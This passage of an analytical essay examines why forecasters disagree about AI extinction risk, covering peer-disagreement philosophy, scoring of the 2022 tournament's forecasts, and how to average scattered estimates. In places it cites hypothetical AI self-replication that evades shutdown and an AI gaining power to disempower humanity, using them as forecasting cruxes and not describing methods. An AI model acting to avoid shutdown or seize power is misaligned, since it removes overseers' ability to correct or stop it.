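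The forecasters most clearly lack a common prior. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, observes that sharing a prior amounts to agreeing in advance on what any piece of evidence would mean. Blake and Yael, the typical pair from the collaboration, disagreed on this. Their conditional estimates imply that a finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown had a likelihood ratio of 1.10 for Blake and 1.48 for Yael. The finding would therefore move their odds further apart, from a factor of 148 to a factor of 199. Both could be following Bayes' rule, because they differ on how likely the finding would be in a dangerous world and in a safe one.

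### Whether different priors are a good excuse

Cowen and Hanson accept that people with different priors can disagree forever, but doubt that this justifies most disagreements. Under their test of ideal disagreement, if two honest reasoners share a prior, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. A concerned participant who has just said 20% should expect the sceptic's next answer to be 20% on average. After eight weeks, anyone in the collaboration could have predicted that the sceptic's answer would be much lower.

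Cowen and Hanson attribute such predictable disagreement to overconfidence. People form opinions partly by accident, through mood or the way a subject first came up, and then assume that they reason better than those who disagree. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call disagreements that depend on this self-flattery dishonest, because people criticise it in others but allow it in themselves. They do not mean that anyone is lying.

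They also ask where different priors come from. Someone who discovered that a memory error had changed one of their old beliefs would want to correct it. A prior acquired by chance seems to deserve the same treatment. An AI safety researcher might ask what she would think if she had spent her career forecasting elections, and a superforecaster might ask what he would think if his friends had worked in AI safety. If their priors differ only by accident, neither has an obvious reason to prefer their own.

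The best reply is that people can hold different priors without thinking themselves cleverer than others. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, and history does not establish which precedent fits AI. Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires a common prior. Aumann attributes the view that it does to the economist John Harsanyi, and admits that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities.

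However, appealing to different priors can justify too much. As Cowen and Hanson point out, if any prior is rational, then almost any belief is rational too. This defence would support an estimate of one in a million as well as one of 99%, and would give an official no reason to take either seriously. It also implies that people should be able to predict each other's estimates, because in the standard theory they know each other's priors. In the 2022 tournament, people who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried others were, although part of that error may come from measuring it in percentage points. Different priors are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

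The charge of overconfidence also doesn't show which estimate is wrong, because it applies to sceptics and concerned people alike. Cowen and Hanson think it applies to nearly everyone. They calculate that if even one academic in 10,000 met their standard, about ten pairs of academics should no longer have dishonest disagreements. They know of none, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion. If stubborn disagreement is this common, finding it among AI forecasters is weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular.

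### Whether to move towards an equally good judge

Philosophers have debated how a person should respond to disagreement from an epistemic peer, someone who knows the evidence equally well and is equally good at judging it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Suppose two friends who seem equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won, and one decides that she is 70% likely to be right. If she did this after every disagreement, she would eventually be almost certain that she was the better judge without ever learning the result of a race, which Elga considers absurd.

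Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of two meteorologists with the same training, data and record of accuracy. One says there is a 55% chance of rain and the other says 45%. Each should move towards the other's estimate unless they have a reason, independent of the disputed forecast, to think the other made the mistake. In another example, two doctors have seen the same evidence about a seriously ill patient, but one gives a 65% chance to a diagnosis that would call for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. The first doctor can't reasonably admit that 35% is just as well supported and still prescribe the treatment because her own number happens to be 65%.

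If the sceptic and the concerned forecaster counted each other as peers, they would both have to move a long way. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, describes the equal weight view as moving halfway to the other person's probability, which would take both to about 10%. Moving halfway in log-odds would take them to 1.7%, so two people who agreed to compromise could still disagree about the result by a factor of six. Elga's own version does not always require an average. Under it, each person asks how likely they would have thought they were to be right if a disagreement like this arose, judging from before they considered the disputed question.

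Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not regard her as a peer on abortion, however clever Beth may be. The dispute about AI also involves disagreements on related questions. A person who thinks that sceptics misjudge how fast technology changes can reasonably expect them to misjudge the risk of extinction too. Sceptics can reasonably expect the same of people who trust long theoretical arguments. Even a philosopher who favours compromise could therefore accept some of the gap between the forecasters.

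Christensen's demand for independent reasons to discount the other side makes it harder to justify staying far apart. The tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on near-term questions, so neither group can claim to be better at forecasting in general. By Christensen's standard, someone who trusts the other side less only because they think its answer about AI is wrong should move towards that answer. Christensen also notes that many philosophers would represent the rational response to meagre evidence as a range of probabilities. A forecaster who accepts this might report a range that includes both 0.12% and 20%, since the evidence would not single out either number.

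Kelly argues that a person who has examined the evidence thoroughly may keep their view when a peer disagrees, and that this can be the only reasonable response. A forecaster who has read the evidence correctly would then not need to compromise with one who has misread it. This lets some people stay at 0.12% or 20%, but when the evidence is this thin, it is hard for either to know that they read it correctly. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that both the original evidence and other people's opinions count. He objects that equal weighting could make an irrational belief reasonable merely because peers share it, as it might if every member of a panel deferred to the same unsupported figure.

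Philosophers have not settled the matter, which is a particular problem for the equal weight view. Weatherson points out that anyone who accepts that view must lose confidence in it on learning that other philosophers reject it. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of the two positions converge. A moderate position would probably require the AI forecasters to move some way towards the other side, by an amount that depends on how good their independent reasons are for trusting themselves.

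### An observation that would separate the two readings

Careful people with different priors and little evidence would keep disagreeing widely, and so would people whose estimates reflect only their temperament. Experts' failure to converge is about as likely in either case, so it can't show whether their estimates carry information.

A better test would be whether people respond to strong evidence as they said they would. The collaboration's sceptics said they would raise their estimates about tenfold if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If evaluators do find this and the sceptics raise their estimates as they said, then those estimates depend on what happens in the world. If the sceptics find reasons not to, the critics who call the numbers uninformative will have a stronger case. The concerned group said it would lower its estimates only slightly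 if 2030 passes without the finding, and a change that small would be harder to detect.

The tournament forecasters who kept their estimates after the release of GPT-4 did not fail such a test, because nobody had recorded beforehand how much a system like that should change those estimates. A good test would also use several findings, since people can honestly doubt whether any single finding meets the agreed criteria.

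Forecasters who kept these promises would show that they respond to evidence, but they could still be giving it the wrong weight, because someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a badly mistaken likelihood ratio. Part of such a mistake can show up sooner, since a person with a wrong idea of how a dangerous or a safe world would develop should also tend to misjudge the chances of nearer-term events.

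## Whether scored forecasts show whom to believe

Some of the 2022 tournament's nearer-term forecasts can now be scored, because the events either happened or didn't happen by the deadline. If one group had forecast them much better than the other, officials would have a reason to believe that group about extinction too, and the spread of estimates would matter less.

### Scores on the first 38 questions

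By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, covering biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Excluding the public, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

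In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who takes the tournament's figures seriously should go by the superforecasters, because past research had found that domain experts forecast worse. The domain experts in this tournament did not forecast worse, which removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction.

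Beating the public is also an easy test. The institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and the typical participant beat neither. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The no-change rule would give human extinction a probability of zero and would be correct in every year before an extinction, so its good score is no reason to trust it about extinction.

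### Who was right about AI

The groups differed more on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
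| Score on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In each row, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios come to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the four outcomes were independent. But general improvements in language models contributed to all four, so a realistic combined ratio is not much higher than the ratio for a single row.

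Other forecasters made the same mistake at about the same time. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) writes that AI performance in the first year of his project fell in the far right tail of what his commissioned forecasters had predicted. He says he underestimated progress too.

More recent forecasts came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey respondents' median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. However, the respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, compared with nearly three years for the tournament's participants.

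Underestimating test scores is also different from underestimating AI's effects on the world. In an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the computing power developers would use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who predicts AI milestones well will probably keep doing so. They doubt that one can infer much about consequences from the milestones, since a system can pass an exam without being able to do the job the exam is meant for.

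The climate questions are a further reason for caution about the experts' advantage. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the experts' median was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were presumably different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. If so, a few years of rapid progress in AI would make the AI experts' forecasts look better even if they had no special insight.

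### Accuracy and extinction estimates

The institute also sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor the worried can therefore claim that the better forecasters share their view.

However, the test included only between 111 people (those who finished) and 169 (those who started), so it could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.15. The accuracy scores were also noisy, because participants answered only some of the shorter-run questions and luck on a few of them could move a person from one accuracy quartile to another. Such noise pulls any measured correlation towards zero.

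Even with a clear correlation, using it to decide whom to believe would have meant assuming that whatever makes someone good at forecasting hydrogen prices also makes them good at judging the risk of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that scoring forecasts has identified people who predict geopolitical events unusually well, but it calls extending these methods to long-range questions an open problem.

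### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record would not show whom to believe, because scoring hardly penalises people who overstate tiny risks. They use two standard scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

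Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F, the better forecaster, would have a 95% chance of outscoring G only if each answered about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overstates small risks.

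The numbers are huge because F and G answer different questions. F may happen to get many events with probabilities near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, and this luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then give the same forecasts, and get the same scores, on the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, so only the remaining 1% could separate them.

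The following calculation is not from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, and F forecasts 0.5% while G forecasts 1%. If the event does not happen, F's log score is higher than G's by ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005 points. If it does happen, F's score is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69 points. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives F an average lead of about 0.0015 points.

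To get the average lead over all questions, write ε for G's minimum of 1% and integrate over every true probability p from 0 to ε. When ε is small, the result is close to

∫ [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen. It is about ∫ p (ln(p/ε))² dp, which is also ε²/4. After N questions, F's total lead has a mean of N times the average lead and a standard deviation of √N times that for one question. For a 95% chance that the total is positive, its mean must be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so N = 1.645² × variance / (average lead)².

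| | Log score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F's average lead per question | ε²/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | ε³/3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Variance of the lead, same questions | ε²/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | ε⁴/3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Questions needed, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different questions | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

About 100,000 questions are therefore enough under either rule. The formula assumes that the total lead is normally distributed, but this is only roughly true because the result depends on about five surprising events. Allowing for this raises the figure for the log score to about 140,000, still roughly a thousandth of the original estimate. For the Brier score, the original estimate is about ten million times too high.

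The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody will answer 100,000 questions, which would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. An AI system could answer that many, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now forecast about as well as the median superforecaster on the institute's own test, although the margins of error are wide. But an AI system's record on unlikely events would not show how human experts judge them.

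The test Narayanan and Kapoor imagine could be much smaller. F and G agree on most of its 100,000 questions, so those questions don't help tell the two apart. If the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough, though they would have to guess which events qualify.

Large exaggerations are easier still to detect. In the thought experiment, G is usually wrong by only a small factor, since half of the events that G overstates have a true probability above 0.5%. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Suppose this person gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions could therefore be enough to detect an error of this size, and the essay is wrong to call it "simply empirically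 undetectable".

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the log score makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of her range, but she scores best on average by reporting the mean of her beliefs. The log score does penalize the low error more. A forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is 1% loses 0.08 points per question on average, while one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses 0.01. (Under the Brier score, both lose the same amount.) If she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, their mean is about 0.5%. That looks like an exaggeration only because, in relative terms, it is much closer to 1% than to one in a million.

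Their stronger objection is that skill at forecasting other events may not transfer to AI extinction. A person who passed the test with 300 unlikely events would have shown good judgment about those events, but we would still need a reason to think that extinction by AI resembles them.

### What reciprocal scoring can validate

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so their forecasts can be scored before 2100. It is less useful if forecasters can predict one another without coming closer to the truth.

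*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger of rewarding forecasters for agreeing. In its example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each could say zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them gains by working harder alone.

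The problem goes away if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too if they want the prize. The last assumption fails for AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both worked for months and ended with medians that differed by a factor of eight, so someone paid to predict the experts' median would do better to study the experts than to study AI.

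Karger and colleagues' mathematical model has a related limit because it assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average, so that more effort brings everyone closer to the truth. If everyone's information were instead too alarming by the same amount, more effort would reduce the noise in each forecast, but the forecasts would converge on a figure that was too high by that amount. The forecasters would still predict one another very well and win their prizes. They would earn just as much if their information were too reassuring by the same amount. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward effort and reduce noise, but it cannot reveal a shared bias.

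The experiment with members of the public does not test for such a bias in long-range forecasts, because participants answered its ten questions in early June 2021 about matters such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases on 30 June, less than four weeks later. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for accuracy on the main measure (p = 0.40), but slightly worse on another, which used the full range of values each person considered likely (p = 0.03). The superforecasters did better than either group on the main measure, so guessing their answers was a good way to guess the truth.

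The method can also discourage people from using what they know, because a forecaster who acts on important evidence that others lack will lose money. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams only help if whoever finds the evidence can convince the others. In the tournament, people shared their evidence about AI for months and convinced hardly anyone.

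These problems affected the tournament's published estimates less than one might expect, because participants gave their own probabilities separately and without payment, so nobody had to report the consensus as their own view to earn a prize. But it also meant that reciprocal scoring did little to make those estimates more careful, except by giving people a reason to think about the subject.

The method's remaining use is to identify good judges. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction, which might suggest that the sceptics are better judges. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether and when computers might have minds, found no such pattern. Of about 50 correlations between skill at predicting peers and other answers, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The survey also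 warns that a person may predict peers well simply by knowing who else is in the sample. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came from earlier tournaments, so they may have known how people like themselves tend to answer.

### What the 2030 questions can show about 2100

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. If they were not, short-run scores are unlikely to identify who can forecast accurately to 2100. If they were, there would be more reason to trust their forecasts for 2100, although doing so would still require extrapolating from eight years to 78.

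Until then, other projects will supply more scores. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Such forecasts resolve much sooner.

Some of the 2030 questions could help show which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one.

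Even if scored forecasts showed whom to believe, they would be better evidence about how fast AI develops than about whether it kills people. In the adversarial collaboration, worried and unworried forecasters agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. A forecaster could predict every milestone correctly and still be badly wrong about the consequences. The questions about loss of control that the collaboration identified as cruxes bear more directly on the disagreement.

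The tournament also asked for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, but if this does not happen, that will be very weak evidence for whom to believe. The AI experts' median was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Both groups thought this very unlikely, so its absence would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003. An expert who gave 0.35% for 2030 and 12% for 2100 should then lower the 2100 estimate to 11.7%.

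## When an average of scattered estimates carries information

Track records do not yet show which experts to believe about extinction, so an official might average their estimates instead of choosing between them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would help, because most forecasters might share the same biases. Whether averaging helps depends on why the estimates differ, and we can work out part of that relationship with algebra.

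### The experts' errors and the error of their mean

Suppose several experts estimate a quantity whose true value is t. Call one expert's estimate x and the mean of all the estimates m. The expert's error, x − t, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t), so its square is

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over all the experts. The differences x − m add up to zero, because m is the mean, so the middle term disappears:

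average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

In words, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates.

If five experts put the risk of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their mean estimate is 12.2% and the standard deviation is 19.3 percentage points. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is therefore at least 19.3 points, whatever the true risk is.

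| True risk | Error of the mean | Typical individual miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 12.2 points | 22.8 points |
| 1% | 11.2 points | 22.3 points |
| 12.2% | 0 points | 19.3 points |
| 50% | 37.8 points | 42.4 points |

The estimates are the same in every row, but the mean could be exactly right or wrong by 38 points. The spread of the estimates is a good reason not to rely on one expert's p(doom), because an expert picked at random will probably be far off. But the spread can't be used to judge the error of the mean.

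The identity also works for people who doubt that a unique event has a true probability. If t is the outcome instead of the true probability, the squared errors become Brier scores, where lower is better. If humanity survives, the five experts' average score is 0.052 and their mean scores 0.015. If it does not, the figures are 0.808 and 0.770. In both cases the mean scores better than the experts do on average, though not always better than the best expert. This advantage is not evidence that the experts know anything, because five people who picked numbers at random would get it too.

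### Noise and shared bias

To say anything about the error of an average, we need a model of where the experts' errors come from. A simple one works in log-odds, because the estimates differ by orders of magnitude:

expert's estimate = true risk + shared bias + personal noise

The true risk here is the probability someone would give after weighing all the present evidence correctly. Shared bias is error that the experts have in common, for instance because they all accept the same mistaken argument. Noise is error that differs from person to person, and averaging many estimates reduces it.

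The quartiles of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament, 0.25% and 12%, give a rough idea of the noise. They are 4.0 apart in log-odds. In a normal distribution the quartiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 3. One standard deviation multiplies or divides an expert's odds by about 19.

With 30 experts, the standard error of their mean log-odds is 2.96/√30, or about 0.54, which is a factor of only 1.7 in odds. If noise were the only problem, an average of 3% would usually mean a true risk between about 1% and 8%, and this panel would be quite informative even though its estimates are widely scattered.

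The shared bias does not show up in the data at all. Thirty estimates centred on 3% would look the same in each of these cases:

- The true risk is 3% and there is no shared bias.
- The true risk is 0.03% and everyone's odds are a hundred times too high.
- The true risk is 76% and everyone's odds are a hundred times too low.

Asking a thousand experts would reduce the noise in the average to a factor of 1.1, but it wouldn't correct a bias that made the average a hundred times too high.

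In this model, the claim that the estimates are unrelated to the truth means that the true risk and the shared bias always add up to the same number, so experts' estimates would centre on 3% however dangerous AI was. The spread around 3% is not evidence for or against this claim.

Agreement would not have shown that the estimates were accurate either. If all 30 experts had said 3%, there would be no noise, but each estimate would have the same error as the average.

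The calculation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Experts who read the same authors and argue in the same teams share some errors. If the 30 experts amounted to five independent schools of thought, the standard error would be about 1.3, or a factor of nearly four.

Comparing two groups can reveal a bias. The AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are 2.1 apart in log-odds, about three times the standard error of the experts' median, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both groups were estimating the same risk, their biases must differ by roughly 2.1, and at least one group's odds must be wrong by a factor of nearly three. The comparison can't show which group that is, and it can't reveal any bias they share.

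### Confidence intervals around a median

Published medians often come with confidence intervals that make them look precise. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament report noticed that some of these intervals were narrow. For the total risk of extinction by 2100, the upper end of the 95% interval was twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain experts, and five times for general specialists in existential risk.

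Another commenter explained that the width of such an interval depends on how many people answer and how tightly their answers cluster near the middle, not on how unsure each person is. Since people prefer round numbers, many may give the same answer.

As an extreme example, suppose 35 people say one in a million, 30 say 1% and 35 say 50%. If we repeatedly draw new samples of 100 from these answers, as the organisers did with theirs, the median will almost always be 1%. The 95% interval for the median therefore runs from 1% to 1%, although 70 of the 100 people gave answers that differ from it by a factor of at least 50.

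An interval of this kind is useful for comparing groups, but it measures only sampling noise. Quadrupling the sample would roughly halve the interval's width even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

### Three averages of the same five numbers

So far "average" has meant either the mean of the probabilities or the mean of the log-odds. Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of n people's odds. The error identity holds on both scales, but the two averages can differ greatly. For the five experts above, the mean probability is 12.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.0%.

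| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The lowest falls to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

If the most sceptical of five experts says one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls tenfold. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero. Seven of the tournament answers that Grilo analysed were exactly zero, so anyone who takes the geometric mean of those answers must first decide what the people who answered zero meant.

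*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the mean. Its main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the resulting probabilities can fail to add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The mean gives each event a third, for a total of 100%.

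A commenter suggested rescaling the three results so that they add up to 100%. The author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two. Someone who averages forecasts of extinction from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and then adds the averages, would face the same problem.

The post also describes a case in which averaging the probabilities is clearly right. One expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and you cannot tell which expert is which. With two experts at 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

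In a counterexample from the comments, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a lottery ticket seem well worth buying. But another commenter described a case with the same numbers where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give a good estimate in both cases.

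Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates. In another example from the post, two experts start at 10%, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the combined ratio is 9, and someone who has both pieces of evidence should say 50%. If both experts had started at 50% and come down to 25%, the combined answer would be 10%. All three averages give 25% in both cases.

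Commenters also reported that on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the median and the average of log-odds have consistently been more accurate than the mean. This record is a reasonable argument for using them on similar questions, but it has the same weakness as other track records when applied to extinction.

### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI Risk

The choice of rule largely determined the headline figure in Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won one of two third prizes in a contest for work that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

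Bates surveyed 42 people from the communities that discuss AI risk. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, they estimated the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe caused by an AI out of human control, given that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% |
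| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These multiply to 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was about 1.6%.

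The results are so low because a high answer can't make up for a low one when probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give a product of only 1.3%. A single low answer makes the product low, and there are six chances of drawing one, so low products are common.

This arithmetic is correct, but critics objected to calling 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. The risk was 50% or higher in about 5% of the simulations. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% must put the overall risk at 2.5% or more, even if the risk in every other simulation were zero. Critics put the arithmetic mean of all the simulations at 9.65%, about six times the 1.6% figure.

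The same thing happens if a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag with 1 red ball in 100 or a bag with 50 in 100. Your chance of drawing red is 25.5%, the average of 1% and 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and anyone who offered bets on red at those odds would lose money on average.

Drawing the answers at random also can't lower the arithmetic mean, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% seems to occur because the averages in the table are themselves geometric means of odds. These are higher than the ordinary mean when most answers are well above 50%, and lower when most are close to zero.

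Bates concedes that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, but considers the distribution more important than any single summary of it. This view has some merit, because if AI is either quite safe or very dangerous, finding out which may be more useful than refining the average. The essay recommends more work on questions such as whether alignment will be easy.

However, the simulated "worlds" differ only in whose answers the computer drew. The finding that half of them had a risk below 3% reflects 42 people's opinions and does not mean that AI is safe in half of all possible futures. The computer also mixed different people's answers at random. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, so keeping each person's answers together would probably have raised the mean.

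The right way to average the estimates depends partly on what they represent. If they are noisy readings of a single risk, with errors that are symmetrical in log-odds, the geometric mean of odds cancels the noise. If they are the risks under rival theories, one of which is true, the arithmetic mean gives the probability to act on. Experts disagree about AI extinction partly through accidents of judgment and partly because they hold different theories of how AI will develop, so their estimates are a mix of the two. A summary of five such estimates should therefore give both averages, 1% and 12%, and explain why they differ.

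### Whether the shared bias runs up or down

Averaging over many experts reduces noise, so the better objection to averages is that the experts may share a bias, however scattered their estimates are. Narayanan and Kapoor think this bias probably pushes estimates upwards. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone convinced that the technology is that powerful may reasonably fear that its effects will be bad. In the smaller AI safety community, they add, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. They suspect that forecasters are biased too, because people who worry about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

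Self-selection could have a very large effect here because opinions are so dispersed. If opinions in some population have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, and only the more worried half joins the field, the average member will be 2.4 above the population's average, so the field's typical odds will be 11 times the population's. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the same selection would raise the odds by only 27%. Wide dispersion is therefore a reason for caution about averages after all, because the result depends heavily on who takes part.

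But selection causes bias only if people joined for reasons unrelated to the truth, and some may have joined because they read the arguments and found them good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that there is too little evidence for this to matter much, and that forecasts mostly reflect what people already believed when they joined.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides a partial check on whether high estimates come mainly from selection into the safety community. It covered published AI researchers in general, who should have given lower estimates than the tournament's AI experts if selection were the main cause. Their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the tournament's experts. The surveyed researchers could still share their field's general tendency to think that AI is powerful, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply.

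A researcher filling in a questionnaire along with thousands of others has almost no audience to signal to, unlike someone who announces a p(doom) on a podcast. The community is also not entirely closed. Schukraft reports that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the tournament report, calling it "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

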